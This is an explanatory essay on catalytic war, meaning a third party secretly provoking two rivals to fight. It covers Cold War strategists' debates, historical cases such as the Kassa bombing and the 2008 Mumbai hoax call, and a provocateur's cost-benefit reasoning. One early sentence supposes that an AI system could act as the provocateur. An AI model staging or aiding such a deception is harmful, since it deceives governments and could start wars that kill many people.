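# Catalytic war: how a third party could provoke conflict between rivals

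## What catalytic war means and where the idea came from

A catalytic war is a war that a third actor deliberately provokes between two rivals. American strategists were discussing it under that name by 1960, with the United States and the Soviet Union as the two rivals. The idea has come back in recent years because artificial intelligence (AI) may make such a provocation easier to stage and harder to trace.

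In a simple case, A and B are nuclear-armed enemies in the middle of a crisis, and C is a smaller, far weaker country that would gain if they ruined each other. C destroys a naval base in A with a nuclear bomb, and nobody claims the attack. A's government knows that B has the weapons and the motive, has no particular reason to think of C, and fears that more bombs are on the way, so it strikes B. B's government knows that it did nothing, sees an unprovoked attack, and strikes back.

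C is the provocateur, and its bomb is the provocation. The provocateur could also be a group, a single person or possibly an AI system, and the provocation could be a staged incident or forged evidence, as long as it makes one rival strike the other. The definition does not require nuclear weapons, although nearly all the early writing assumed them.

The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction between other substances without being changed itself. James Johnson, who writes on nuclear strategy and AI, explains in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the third party in a catalytic war would likewise be unharmed by the conflict it provoked. A catalyst also supplies none of the energy that a reaction releases, much as the hostility and nearly all of the weapons in a catalytic war belong to the rivals.

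The destructiveness of nuclear weapons suggested the idea of catalytic war, but it is also the idea's greatest weakness, because a provocateur anywhere near either rival would be taking a large risk with its own population. Donald Brennan, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' journal *Daedalus*, that fallout from one large thermonuclear weapon could kill unprotected people across several thousand square miles. A congressional hearing in 1959 examined a hypothetical attack on the United States with 263 bombs.

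### The nuclear background

A acts hastily in the example because of the state of nuclear forces at the time. The central concept was deterrence, which Brennan described as a threat to punish the other side if it does what the threat is meant to prevent. Between nuclear powers, the punishment is retaliation, a nuclear strike in answer to a nuclear strike. The threat is credible only if enough forces would survive the first strike to retaliate, and in 1960 many strategists doubted that enough would.

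Kahn, a strategist on the staff of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US Air Force, showed why in an essay for Daedalus. American strategic bombers had about fifty home bases. Suppose that the Soviet Union secretly acquired 300 missiles and aimed six at each base, and that each missile had one chance in two of working. A given base would then survive only if all six failed, which is one chance in sixty-four. Kahn concluded that the odds were better than even that no base at all would survive. (On his own assumptions the figure is nearer 45 percent, but the point stands.)

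Forces this exposed create pressure to preempt, or strike first because the other side seems about to strike. The side that goes first destroys much of the enemy's force on the ground and takes a weaker blow in return. Kahn pointed out that fear alone could trigger such a strike, since each side might attack only because it expected the other to preempt. He imagined an American submarine accidentally firing its missiles at the United States. Soviet observers detect the explosions, cannot tell where the missiles came from, and may decide that waiting is too dangerous. The Americans may know what happened and still feel pressed to attack, because they cannot be sure how Moscow will interpret it. A war that began this way would be catalytic if a third country's deliberate act, rather than an accident, had triggered it.

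Governments would also have had very little time. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Schelling (1960) wrote that radar, infrared satellites and a system for reporting nuclear explosions might together give the United States the few minutes it needed to launch before its missiles and aircraft were lost. When an alarm sounds, a government with such a system can launch and risk starting a war over a false alarm, or wait and risk losing its means of retaliation if the alarm is real.

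A country can escape that choice with a survivable force, meaning a retaliatory force that an enemy's first strike cannot destroy. Missiles in underground concrete sites, mobile missiles, missile submarines and bombers that stay in the air all served this purpose to some degree. A country with such a force has time to find out what happened. This mattered a great deal to Schelling because he held that hurried decisions, not accidents as such, cause wars.

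The Nth-country problem, the worry that each additional state with nuclear weapons adds new dangers, is also part of the background. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain already had them, and France tested its first bomb in February 1960. Kahn named catalytic war as one of the major reasons why some people feared the spread of the bomb to "ambitious" powers. Every new nuclear state might try to provoke a war between others, but it also adds to the list of suspects, and a government with several suspects has less reason to assume that its main enemy was behind an attack.

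### From a novel to a journal article

Schelling complained in 1960 that novelists had written more explicitly than professional analysts about how a nuclear war might begin. Of the three novels he discussed, only Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* (1957) has smaller countries start the chain of events that leads to war. In one of the others, Soviet leaders choose war during a Middle Eastern crisis, and in the other, a rogue American general tries to force his country into it.

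As Schelling summarised the plot, Albania drops a bomb on Naples. Another bomb falls on Tel Aviv, and nobody knows who dropped it. The United States and Britain respond with gestures against Egypt, Egypt bombs Washington, and the United States retaliates against the Soviet Union. Someone had to make that last decision within minutes, and the Australians who look back on it believe he chose wrongly. China then takes the opportunity to finish off the Soviet Union, and the two countries attack each other with radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material.

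This plot already contains most of the later idea: small nuclear powers, a bomb of unknown origin, retaliation against the wrong country, and no time to think. But at least in Schelling's telling, nobody sets out to provoke a war between the rivals. Egypt bombs Washington over a quarrel of its own, not to set the Americans against the Russians. Schelling also suspected that Shute had made his task too easy, since a storyteller given false alarms, misunderstandings, Nth-country problems and two large countries that wanted a war anyway could reach disaster by almost any route. He granted that the picture, caricature or not, probably matched what most people meant by accidental war.

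Kahn's essay in Daedalus on the hazards of the arms race appeared while he was turning a series of lectures into the book *On Thermonuclear War*. He described catalytic war as the notion that a third party may "deliberately start a war between the two major powers for reasons of its own." He listed it fifth and last among the ways war could start, after accident, games of brinkmanship that neither side backs out of, deliberate calculation, and escalation from a smaller conflict. The list ran roughly from most to least probable by his own estimate. He called even accidental war improbable and said he would be hard to convince that the risk was above one in ten a year, so ranking catalytic war last meant he thought it quite unlikely.

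Kahn divided the idea into two versions. In the usual one, an ambitious country ranked third, fourth or fifth in the world gets the top two to eliminate each other and so moves up two places. Kahn found this implausible, partly because the risks to the triggering country were so great that he could hardly believe any government would decide to run them and then go through with it. He gave more weight to the likelihood that the United States and the Soviet Union would adopt slow-reacting systems with many stops on the way to all-out war. Still, he did not rule out that a country could succeed if it had the means and tried hard enough.

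Kahn took more seriously the version in which a desperate country believes that only a war can solve its problem. India, losing to China, might try by any means to bring the United States in against China and the Soviet Union. Or China, hard pressed over Formosa (Taiwan), might tell Moscow that it was going to attack the United States the next day, and that the Americans would hit the Soviet Union whether or not the Soviets joined in. Kahn admitted that these cases sounded somewhat implausible as he had put them.

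In the Chinese case, though, China hides nothing from Moscow, and nobody has to mistake one country's attack for another's. Kahn's term thus covered more than anonymous bombs. He suggested that it might extend to any case in which a country uses military or diplomatic power to draw larger ones into a conflict, which would make the First World War a catalytic war that Serbia and Austria set off. That definition would include many ordinary alliance wars. Limiting the term to cases where a provocateur means to make two rivals fight identifies a distinct danger.

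Other strategists gave the idea even less attention. In *On Escalation and Deterrence*, a paper he wrote at MIT under a US Navy contract, the political scientist Pool (1961) observed that discussions of nuclear war usually concentrated on a deliberate strategic strike, and that authors sometimes added accidental and catalytic war "as afterthoughts". He complained that escalation from limited conflicts, which he considered by far the most important danger, was treated the same way, but he did not ask for more attention to catalytic war.

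Pool argued that neither superpower could hope to escape unacceptable damage from the other's second strike. A government would therefore resort to strategic nuclear weapons only if it felt in overwhelming and imminent danger, and such danger would arise only within more limited struggles. If Pool was right, an unexplained explosion during a period of calm would probably not be enough to provoke a nuclear war, and a provocateur would need a confrontation already in progress.

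Kobe (1962) developed the idea at length the following year in *A theory of catalytic war*, an eighteen-page article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. The idea did not win general acceptance. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, reports that many considered the Cold War concept unworkable, though he argues for reviving it in the light of AI. He also notes, in his Modern War Institute article, that no catalytic nuclear war ever took place. We can learn something from that record, but less than it might seem, because it is equally consistent with nobody having been tempted to try and with the rivals' precautions being enough to defeat any attempt.

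### The argument in three premises

Stripped of its Cold War setting, the case for taking catalytic war seriously comes down to three claims:

1. Someone with the means to stage a convincing provocation would try it.
2. The victim would blame its rival and not the provocateur.
3. The victim would retaliate, on a scale that started a war, before the error came out.

All three conditions have to hold. A catalytic war does not start if nobody attempts a provocation, if investigators trace it correctly, or if the government they wrongly advise is patient enough not to retaliate. Its probability is the chance of an attempt, multiplied by the chance of wrong blame given an attempt, multiplied by the chance of retaliation in time given wrong blame. If each of these were one in five, for illustration, the product would be one in 125. This is one reason the idea tended to end up at the bottom of lists.

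Kahn's two objections fit into this scheme. The danger to the triggering country is a reason to doubt that anyone would try, and slow-reacting forces are a reason to doubt that retaliation would come too soon. Neither objection addresses blame. When discussing catalytic war, Kahn did not ask how a government would identify its attacker, although his submarine example depends on the difficulty of doing so. Pool's work also gives reason to doubt the scale of any retaliation. He thought that even a limited nuclear war in Europe or Asia would probably stop short of attacks on the American and Soviet homelands, so a mistaken strike need not grow into a general war.

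Multiplying the odds can also mislead, because the same circumstances affect every step. One in five for each step is a fair guess only if all the steps are judged in the same circumstances. In a crisis, a government is quicker to suspect its rival and more afraid to wait, so wrong blame and early retaliation both become more likely. A provocateur who understands this will make the attempt during a crisis.

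## Telling catalytic war apart from accidents, pretexts and proxy wars, with historical cases

Under the narrow definition, neither Kahn's accidental submarine launch nor his Chinese plan to draw Moscow into a war with the United States counts as catalytic. Four conditions separate a catalytic war from events that look like one:

1. A third actor, separate from both rivals, stages the provocation.
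2. The third actor intends the rivals to fight each other.
3. It hides its part, or points the blame at one of the rivals.
4. One rival then decides for itself to strike the other.

### What remains when a condition is missing

In a pretext, the attacker manufactures its own excuse for war, with no third party involved. On the evening of 31 August 1939, a small party of SS men posing as Polish insurgents seized the German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border, and broadcast a short message in Polish. They left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a local man with known Polish sympathies whom the Gestapo had arrested the day before. German propaganda blamed Poland. German troops had already crossed the border when Hitler complained to the Reichstag about Polish border incidents the next day. After the war, Alfred Naujocks, the SS officer who led the party, revealed the details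 in an affidavit for the Nuremberg trials.

Gleiwitz was a false flag, but the government that staged it was also the one that went to war over it. Hitler had fixed the hour of the invasion before Naujocks's men entered the station, so the raid did not deceive the person who made the decision. It was aimed at the German public and at foreign governments that might hesitate to stand by Poland. The distinction also matters for defence, because better evidence and more time can help a government that sincerely believes its rival has attacked it, but they are no use against one that knows the attack is fake.

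A plot in which part of a government deceives the rest can have features of both a pretext and a catalytic provocation. Officers who bomb their own town to push a reluctant head of state into war belong to one of the rivals, but they mislead the people who decide on war, just as a foreign provocateur would.

An event that meets the other conditions but lacks the intention is an accident or a false alarm. The missile that killed two people in a Polish village in November 2022 raised fears of a wider war, although nobody appears to have aimed it at Poland. False news can have a similar effect. In 2016, as Johnson recounts in his Modern War Institute article, the website AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister warned Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, and the Israeli defence ministry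 then said the story was false. Whether this was a failed provocation or a dangerous accident depends on whether the publisher wanted a clash between the two countries or only wanted readers.

Intention is usually the hardest condition to prove, and it can come in degrees, since a provocateur may want a crisis but not a war. It still matters in practice because someone who causes a false alarm by mistake has no reason to prolong it and may help clear it up. A provocateur picks the worst moment and may have more false evidence ready if the first piece fails to convince.

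The third condition excludes open incitement. A country that urges two others to fight may have the same selfish motives as a provocateur, but the two countries know who is urging them and can ask what it stands to gain.

Under the fourth condition, one of the rivals must itself decide to strike, even if the provocateur uses a rival's own weapons. Suppose C's hackers launched one of A's missiles at B. A's government would have decided nothing, but B's government would still have to choose whether to retaliate, and it might doubt that A would start a war with a single missile. If neither rival strikes, the provocation has failed, though the rivals may still mobilise their forces, trade accusations or catch the culprit.

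A case can meet these conditions even if the war would have happened anyway. If both sides were already planning a war and a provocateur only made it start a few weeks earlier, the provocateur would bear much less responsibility for it than one that set two cautious governments against each other.

### Bait and bleed, proxy wars and dangerous allies

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the political scientist John Mearsheimer uses the term "bait and bleed" for getting two rivals into a long war that exhausts them both while the baiter stays out and keeps its strength. His example is Catherine the Great of Russia, who hoped Austria and Prussia would go to war with revolutionary France. In 1791 she told her secretary that she was racking her brains to push the two courts into French affairs. She said, "I want to get them involved in that business to have my hands free."

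Catherine had the same motive that Kahn attributed to an ambitious provocateur. She kept her reasons secret, but she did not stage a French attack, and an Austrian minister who distrusted her could discount her advice. It is also doubtful how much her encouragement mattered, since it was France that declared war on Austria, in April 1792. Russian troops marched into Poland the following month.

Bait and bleed describes the outsider's goal, whereas catalytic war describes its method. A forged attack would be one way to bait, but Kahn's desperate country, which wants a larger power to rescue it, would not want a long war of exhaustion. Mearsheimer uses a separate term, bloodletting, for prolonging a war that the rivals began without any provocation from the outsider. His example is Senator Harry Truman's suggestion in 1941 that the United States should help whichever of Germany and the Soviet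 Union was losing.

In a proxy war, an outside power arms, pays or directs others to fight its enemy, as the United States did when it armed Afghan rebels against Soviet troops in the 1980s. Sponsors often conceal their role, which makes proxy war look like catalytic war. But the rebels in a proxy war know whom they are fighting and usually had a quarrel with that enemy before the sponsor arrived. In a catalytic war, the provocateur gets two countries to fight each other, though neither is working for it.

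An ally can also draw its patron into a war, as Kahn's Chinese leaders hoped to do with Moscow. The ally fights in its own name, and the patron joins because it promised to or because the ally's defeat would harm it too much. This would be catalytic only if the ally secretly attacked its patron and made the attack look like the enemy's work.

The political scientist Vipin Narang uses "catalytic" in another sense, for one of three ways in which a regional nuclear power can plan to use its weapons. Andrew Coe explains all three in McAllister, Coe and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17* (2015), a set of reviews of Narang's book *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era*. A state with a catalytic posture intends its weapons mainly to make a friendly patron intervene in a dire emergency. For example, a small state losing a war might ready its bombs where American satellites would see them,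 hoping that Washington would step in before they were used. Under assured retaliation, a state makes sure that it can strike the enemy's territory even after an all-out attack. Under asymmetric escalation, it plans to use nuclear strikes against conventional forces that it could not otherwise stop.

Arms Control Wonk (2015), a blog on nuclear policy, names South Africa, Israel and Pakistan as the states that started with a catalytic posture. Narang (2010), in *Posturing for Peace*, dates Pakistan's switch to asymmetric escalation to 1998. The catalytic posture has a mixed record. Coe agrees that the United States intervened effectively in every crisis Pakistan faced between 1986 and 1991, but he concludes from Narang's case studies that Israel's posture failed to deter serious attacks. He also objects that Narang treats South Africa as having a reliable patron, even though Narang concedes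 that the chance of American intervention may have been barely above zero.

A catalytic posture reverses the roles in a catalytic war. The small state is already one side in the conflict, and the third party is the powerful patron it wants to bring in. South Asian Voices, a website on South Asian security, points out that the regional state takes the initiative in Narang's account. That state has to act openly, because its patron must know who is threatening to escalate and why. The posture could still lead to a great-power war if the enemy also had a powerful patron and both patrons intervened, but each would know who had called it in.

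### The bombing of Kassa

The bombing of Kassa in June 1941 may be a catalytic provocation that worked. Kassa (now Košice, Slovakia) was then in Hungary, which had stayed out of the war when Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June. Around midday on 26 June, three aircraft bombed the city, destroyed the post office and disappeared into the clouds before Hungarian fighters could reach them. The chapter *War and Radicalization* (Cambridge University Press, 2023) puts the death toll in the dozens, though other counts are lower. No country claimed responsibility.

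The news reached Budapest at 1:45 pm, with reports of Russian writing on bomb fragments. Within about 15 minutes, the chief of the general staff, Henrik Werth, and the defence minister, Károly Bartha, were with Admiral Horthy, Hungary's head of state. They told him categorically that the Soviet Union was to blame and demanded war. Horthy ordered air strikes, and Hungarian aircraft bombed a Soviet town at dawn the next day. At ten that morning, the prime minister, László Bárdossy, announced on the radio that Hungary was at war.

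The evidence did not justify such certainty. Béla Csejtey, an anti-aircraft officer whose account appears in *War and Radicalization*, saw red stars on the planes but thought they looked German-made. Bárdossy had doubts too, and two women who lived in Kassa at the time remembered that nobody there believed the official story. The Soviet Union also had little reason to want another enemy. Three days before the raid, its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had offered to support Hungary's claims to Romanian territory if Hungary stayed neutral. Bárdossy did not tell his ministers about the offer.

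Historians still disagree about who sent the planes. Borsányi (1983), in *Die neueren östlichen Veröffentlichungen und westlichen Erkenntnisse über den »Casus Belli«*, considered the bombers' nationality unresolved after writing a book on the raid. One common explanation is that Soviet crews hit Kassa through a navigational error while looking for Prešov, a town in Slovakia, which had just entered the war on Germany's side.

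*Kassa bombázásával kapcsolatos feltételezések, elképzelések egykor és ma, szlovák levéltári források alapján* (Baucsek, 2023), which draws on Slovak archives, all but rules this out. Baucsek found no Soviet bombing of Slovak territory in June or July 1941, nor any confirmed violation of Slovak airspace. He also argues that the raid was unlike the Soviet raids of those weeks. Soviet bombers over Romania usually flew high and bombed inaccurately, whereas the planes over Kassa came in at medium height and hit the city with 29 bombs, of which 27 exploded. An American military attaché, Major Partridge, noticed the same contrast at the time, because his Romanian colleague had told him that only two of sixty Russian bombs dropped on Bucharest went off.

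These arguments have some force, but they do not rule out an accident. If a single flight heading for Prešov had got lost and bombed Kassa instead, it would have left the record that Baucsek found, with some bombs on Kassa and none on Slovakia. The Romanian figure also looks doubtful, because Baucsek's own evidence includes a Slovak diplomatic report that recorded six collapsed houses and four deaths in the first raid on Bucharest.

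Baucsek leaves the culprit open, although he does dismiss the theory that Slovak planes carried out the raid, since Slovakia had neither a suitable bomber nor much of a motive. The main remaining theories would place the same bombs in quite different categories:

| Who sent the planes | Why | What the raid would be |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet crews looking for Prešov | To bomb Slovakia | An accident |
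| The Soviet security police | To make Hungary a defeated enemy that Moscow could later dominate | A Soviet provocation with no third actor |
| Germany | To bring Hungary into the war without owing it anything | A catalytic provocation |
| Hungarian officers | To push Horthy into war | A pretext staged by a faction |
| Czechoslovak pilots based in the Soviet Union | To put Hungary on the losing side and recover land it had annexed | A catalytic provocation |

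The German theory has some support. Finland captured Soviet DB-3 bombers in the winter of 1939–40 and sent one to a German test centre in 1941, so German pilots could have learned to fly the type. Baucsek also suggests a motive. Slovak diplomats in Bucharest reported that Romania wanted to save its army for a war against Hungary, and Germany could have eased that concern by getting Hungary to commit troops too. If Hungary volunteered, it could not demand territory in return. But most of the documents date from after the raid, and they do not include an order or a flight log. Germany also had not planned on Hungarian help and was advancing quickly without it.

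Hungarian officers had considered such tricks before. In 1938 a general staff officer, Sándor Homlok, drew up a plan to paint Hungarian planes in Czechoslovak colours and bomb a Hungarian town. According to the American historian Thomas Sakmyster, Bartha asked the Germans in April 1941 to do much the same with Yugoslav markings. Sakmyster suspects that Homlok, by then military attaché in Berlin, helped to arrange the raid on Kassa. This evidence shows that Hungarian officers were open to staging an attack and had an opportunity to do so, but it doesn't prove that they staged this one.

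The Hungarian historian Ignác Romsics compares the Hungarian government's reaction to the raid with the reactions of other neutral countries. German planes bombed Dublin by mistake in 1941, and American planes repeatedly hit Swedish and Swiss towns later in the war, but Ireland, Sweden and Switzerland all stayed out of the fighting. Romsics concludes that Hungary's leaders saw a Soviet threat in the raid because they wanted to see one. So even if the raid was a catalytic provocation, the provocateur needed very little skill, because influential people in the Hungarian government already wanted the war.

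### The hoax call after the Mumbai attacks

In 2008, Pakistan's leaders at first took a provocation seriously, but they did not go to war. On 26 November, gunmen began a series of attacks in Mumbai. The Financial Express' *India blasts Pakistan over hoax Mumbai call* (2008), a Reuters report, gave the death toll as 171 and noted that India blamed Pakistani militants. Two days into the crisis, a man who said he was the Indian foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, reached Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, by telephone. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008), the caller threatened military action unless Pakistan acted against the attackers.

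Zardari put the air force on high alert. The alert lasted for 24 hours while the military watched for signs of an Indian attack, according to a Reuters dispatch republished by RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster. Cockburn (2008), in *Pakistan on full military alert after hoax call*, also reported that the military believed India might be moving towards armed action. The caller also tried to reach the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, but American officials ran their own checks and did not put him through.

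Mukherjee said he heard about the conversation from "third countries" and immediately told them and Pakistan that he had not made the call. Pakistan's information minister, Sherry Rehman, maintained that the call came from a verified number at the Indian foreign ministry. Mukherjee then accused Pakistan of leaking the story.

A year later, *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* appeared in Dawn, the Pakistani newspaper that had first reported the call. Investigators told the paper that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in prison for the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. They said he used a smuggled mobile phone with a British SIM card and first rang Mukherjee's office, claiming to be the president of Pakistan. The operator promised that the minister would call back, and Indian officials began to verify the call. Sheikh then rang Zardari,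 claiming to be Mukherjee. According to the investigators, the call from the genuine Indian number was the Indians checking who had rung them.

If this account is right, a prisoner used a telephone to attempt a double-sided provocation, which targets both rivals so that each blames the other. He was a third actor who posed as each government in turn, and the investigators believed that he meant to raise tension between India and Pakistan. It is less clear whether he wanted a full war. The attempt failed at the fourth condition, because Pakistan went on alert but did not strike.

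There are reasons for caution, though. Dawn did not name the investigators, and the army's spokesman refused to believe their claim that the caller had also got through to the army chief. Their timeline is also odd. They said that they had solved the case within hours and that intelligence agents raided the prison the next morning, yet Rehman was still insisting more than a week later that the call had come from an Indian number. Perhaps nobody had told her, or perhaps the government preferred not to admit that a prisoner had fooled its president.

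The hoax is also not evidence of whether the planners of the Mumbai attacks wanted India and Pakistan to fight. Dawn reported that Sheikh had close ties to the leaders of Lashkar-i-Taiba, the group that India held responsible, but that nobody knew whether he was acting on their instructions. If the planners did want a war, the attacks were another failed provocation, one that did not depend on hiding the attackers' identity. India could have identified the group correctly and still been wrong about whether the Pakistani state had ordered the attacks. A militant group with known links to one rival can exploit that uncertainty without planting false evidence.

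### What so few cases can show

These cases cannot establish a success rate. Gleiwitz was not a catalytic provocation, Kassa may not have been one, and the account of the hoax call depends heavily on anonymous investigators. Even three certain attempts that all failed would be weak evidence about the rate, because provocateurs who succeeded 63 percent of the time would still fail three times in a row about once in twenty.

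The known cases probably overrepresent clumsy deceptions, because successful ones are harder to discover. The details of Gleiwitz emerged because Germany lost the war and the Allies could question the man who led the raid. Historians would record a fully successful catalytic war as an ordinary war and name the wrong aggressor. A nuclear one might destroy both the evidence and the people who could have examined it. Any count of disguised cyber operations has the same problem.

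The bias also runs in the other direction, because leaders who regret a war have good reason to claim that somebody tricked them into it. Horthy wrote in his memoirs that German pilots had staged the raid on Kassa, which shifted the blame for his own decision. Soviet prosecutors at Nuremberg presented a similar statement from a Hungarian general, who may have given it under duress. Suspected provocations therefore probably outnumber real ones, even though some real ones have probably never been proven.

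These cases are better evidence of how a provocation might work than of how often one does. They suggest that what a government already wanted can matter more than how convincing the deception is. Hungary went to war within a day on thin evidence, while Pakistan's president seems to have believed a threat of war and still held back. But Hungary faced no threat of nuclear attack, Pakistan was not responding to an explosion on its territory, and neither government had to decide within minutes whether to launch nuclear weapons.

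## Why a third party might want rivals to fight

The argument for catalytic war starts from the claim that someone able to stage a convincing provocation would try it. Forecasters of nuclear proliferation once made a similar assumption, that countries able to build the bomb would do so. Albert Wohlstetter reviewed their failed predictions in a 1976 essay reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), a collection of writings by the strategists Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter. Soon after the Second World War, the chemist Harold Urey forecast that half a dozen countries could have nuclear weapons in as few as five years. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow claimed that a dozen or more states would need perhaps six years to get the bomb. Yet only three more countries tested a nuclear explosive in the 22 years after Britain's first test. Wohlstetter argued that the forecasters had looked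 at what countries could build and largely ignored whether they had good reasons to build it.

Many governments and armed groups could stage an incident between two rivals, but few would be better off if the rivals went to war.

### Four kinds of provocateur

Kahn's ambitious country moves up two places only if both top powers are ruined. If one of them wins quickly, the provocateur faces a victor with no rival left to restrain it. A fourth-ranked country would also move up two places without taking the risk, so every middling power has some reason to leave the provocation to another. In his Daedalus essay, Kahn doubted that even a "moderately irresponsible" leader would start a nuclear war for positive gains, although he thought someone like Hitler might.

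A country that is about to lose a war has a stronger motive, because it compares the gamble with defeat. Kahn thought that governments unwilling to fight for gain might still fight if not fighting looked more dangerous. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost 20 to 30 million people and about a third of its wealth in the Second World War, and he believed that even an average Soviet citizen would have accepted that price to escape Nazi rule. Schwartz and Derber (1989), in *The Nuclear Seduction*, make a related point in a preface they added in 1992. Some of the states that might acquire nuclear weapons, they write, face conventional military threats to their survival, unlike any existing nuclear power. (Israel, which they list as a nuclear power, is arguably an exception.)

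But a desperate country can usually seek help openly, as in Narang's catalytic posture. Deception becomes attractive when the country has no protector or its protector has already refused to help. The country must then trick a powerful government into a war that government has decided is not worth fighting, and must do so before its own army collapses.

Armed groups can lose a great deal when two rivals make peace. On the night of 18 February 2007, bombs on the Samjhauta Express, a train service linking India and Pakistan, killed 68 people, most of them Pakistanis. Pakistan's foreign minister was due in Delhi two days later for talks. Suspicion fell first on militants based in Pakistan. Indian investigators later charged Hindu nationalists, but an Indian court acquitted them in 2019. Nobody has established who planted the bombs or why, but extremists on either side could have hoped to wreck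 the talks. The minister came anyway, and that week the two governments signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidents with nuclear weapons.

A group of this kind needs much less than a war. A cancelled meeting or a closed border may be enough. Other groups might want the war itself, because it would bring them recruits and weapons and weaken the governments that hunt them.

An apocalyptic sect may also want the war, and may not see the destruction as a drawback. At Charles Manson's trial in 1970, prosecutors argued that he had sent his followers to murder strangers in Los Angeles, and to make the killings look like the work of black militants, to start a race war he had prophesied. They said the followers planned to hide in the desert and come out afterwards to rule. Some writers dispute that this was the real motive. If it was, Manson was planning a catalytic war between races, with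 himself as the ambitious third party.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose leader prophesied a nuclear Armageddon, had chemists, and in 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. But the attack's immediate purpose seems to have been to disrupt an expected police raid. Leaders who preach the end of the world can still devote most of their effort to keeping their organisation alive.

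### When the gamble pays

A provocateur that weighed the consequences would compare an attempt with doing nothing. In the simplest version, the attempt is worth making if

p × G > d × P + p × H

Here p is the chance that the provocation starts the war, and G is what the provocateur gains from that war. The provocateur's chance of being discovered is d, and P is the punishment that follows. H is the harm the war does to the provocateur, and it is multiplied by p because the harm occurs only if the war starts.

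The condition can be rearranged as p × (G − H) > d × P. If the war would harm the provocateur more than it helped, the left side is negative. A better chance of success then makes the attempt a worse idea, and no amount of skill in deception can make it worthwhile. If the war would help more than it harmed, whether the attempt is worthwhile depends on how the chance of success compares with the chance of discovery.

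A made-up example shows how much the motive matters. Suppose an ambitious country values the war at 100 units, expects 60 units of harm from it, and would suffer 200 units of punishment if caught. With a one in ten chance of success, its expected gain before punishment is 4 units, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 2 percent. A country on the edge of conquest might also value escape at 100 units, but it is about to lose most of what a war or a punishment could destroy, so the harm is only 20 units and the punishment only 50. With the same chance of success, it can accept any chance of discovery below 16 percent.

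Wohlstetter reasoned similarly about superpowers. He held that deterrence was "a matter of comparative risks", meaning that a potential attacker weighs attacking against its other options. In a letter that Zarate and Sokolski also print, he quotes a RAND study from the 1950s, which argued that a surprise attack on the United States should look worse to Moscow than almost anything else it might do, including accepting defeat in a limited war. By that standard, a threat that easily deters a country with good alternatives may not deter a desperate one.

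The risk of punishment also depends on whether the provocation works, which a single figure for punishment doesn't show. The provocateur is in most danger when the attempt fails and it has gained nothing, because both rivals still have their armed forces and a shared reason to find the culprit. A successful provocation may leave them unable to look, but one rival may also survive with enough weapons to punish the provocateur.

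A provocateur acts on its own estimates, which may be wrong. Kahn warned that missile attacks looked so calculable on paper that planners might overlook unreliable data, leaks to enemy intelligence and bad luck. A provocateur has to predict how a frightened foreign government will behave, which is much harder to calculate than a missile's accuracy. It could be overconfident and attempt a provocation that had almost no chance of working, or be too cautious and pass up one that would have worked.

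### Why most states would decline

The harm term has grown since Kahn wrote. In 1960 the obvious physical danger to a bystander was fallout, which was worst for countries downwind of the explosions. Since 1983, climate scientists have warned that soot from burning cities could also block sunlight and ruin harvests on other continents, so distance offers less protection than it once seemed to. A rising power that sells most of its exports to the two rivals would also lose most of its export market. For an ambitious country, which has a working economy and expects to survive to benefit from its new rank, H may well exceed G. If it does, provoking the war would not be worthwhile even if the country's role were never discovered.

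Discovery would be disastrous for a small state even if it had nuclear weapons. One idea from the 1960s was that a small nuclear force might protect its owner indirectly, by letting the owner set one superpower against the other. Wohlstetter (1968) replied in *Strength, Interest and New Technologies* that the technical weaknesses of small forces limited their value for this purpose too. According to Sokolski's commentary in *Nuclear Heuristics*, Wohlstetter calculated that the Soviet Union would need only a small percentage of its strategic forces to neutralise the whole French force. A provocateur with a similar arsenal could not expect to deter a superpower from punishing it.

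A small state could also lose its protector. Sokolski recalls a student seminar in 1976 at which Wohlstetter called Israel's acquisition of nuclear weapons a mistake. Wohlstetter argued that good relations with the United States would protect Israel anyway, and that Israel would run severe risks if those relations soured. A client caught trying to trick its patron into a nuclear war would severely damage their relationship, even if the patron did not retaliate.

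A single explosion would also not look much like the start of a superpower's war. Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND spent years studying how the Soviet Union might destroy American bombers on the ground. The smallest attacks in their studies used about 30 bombs of 40 kilotons each, at a time when American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 400 bombs. An attacker who hoped to escape retaliation had to hit dozens of bases at nearly the same moment. One bomb on a naval base would leave most of the bombers intact and put their crews on alert, which a real first striker would want to avoid. Kahn thought an attack by a single plane was very unlikely to start a war, although he had in mind a deranged American pilot attacking the Soviet Union.

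The provocateur could use more bombs to make its attack more convincing, but a small nuclear power would use up much of its arsenal, and every additional aircraft or missile is another chance for someone to see where it came from. Survivable forces also make it harder to provoke a war. Schelling listed "mischief-inspired" attacks, along with accidents and false alarms, among the dangers that such forces would help to combat. If they reduced the chance of success from one in ten to one in a hundred, the attack would be worthwhile for the ambitious country in the example only if the chance of discovery were below 0.2 percent.

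A lone bomb might still be convincing as a limited attack rather than a first strike. Kahn imagined an aggressor with a very strong deterrent destroying two or three of an opponent's major cities to punish it for interfering. During a crisis, a government could read one explosion as a limited attack of this sort, meant to frighten it into backing down. It might then reply with one strike on one target. That nuclear exchange would be a catastrophe and could spread, but it would not give the ambitious country the mutual ruin it wanted.

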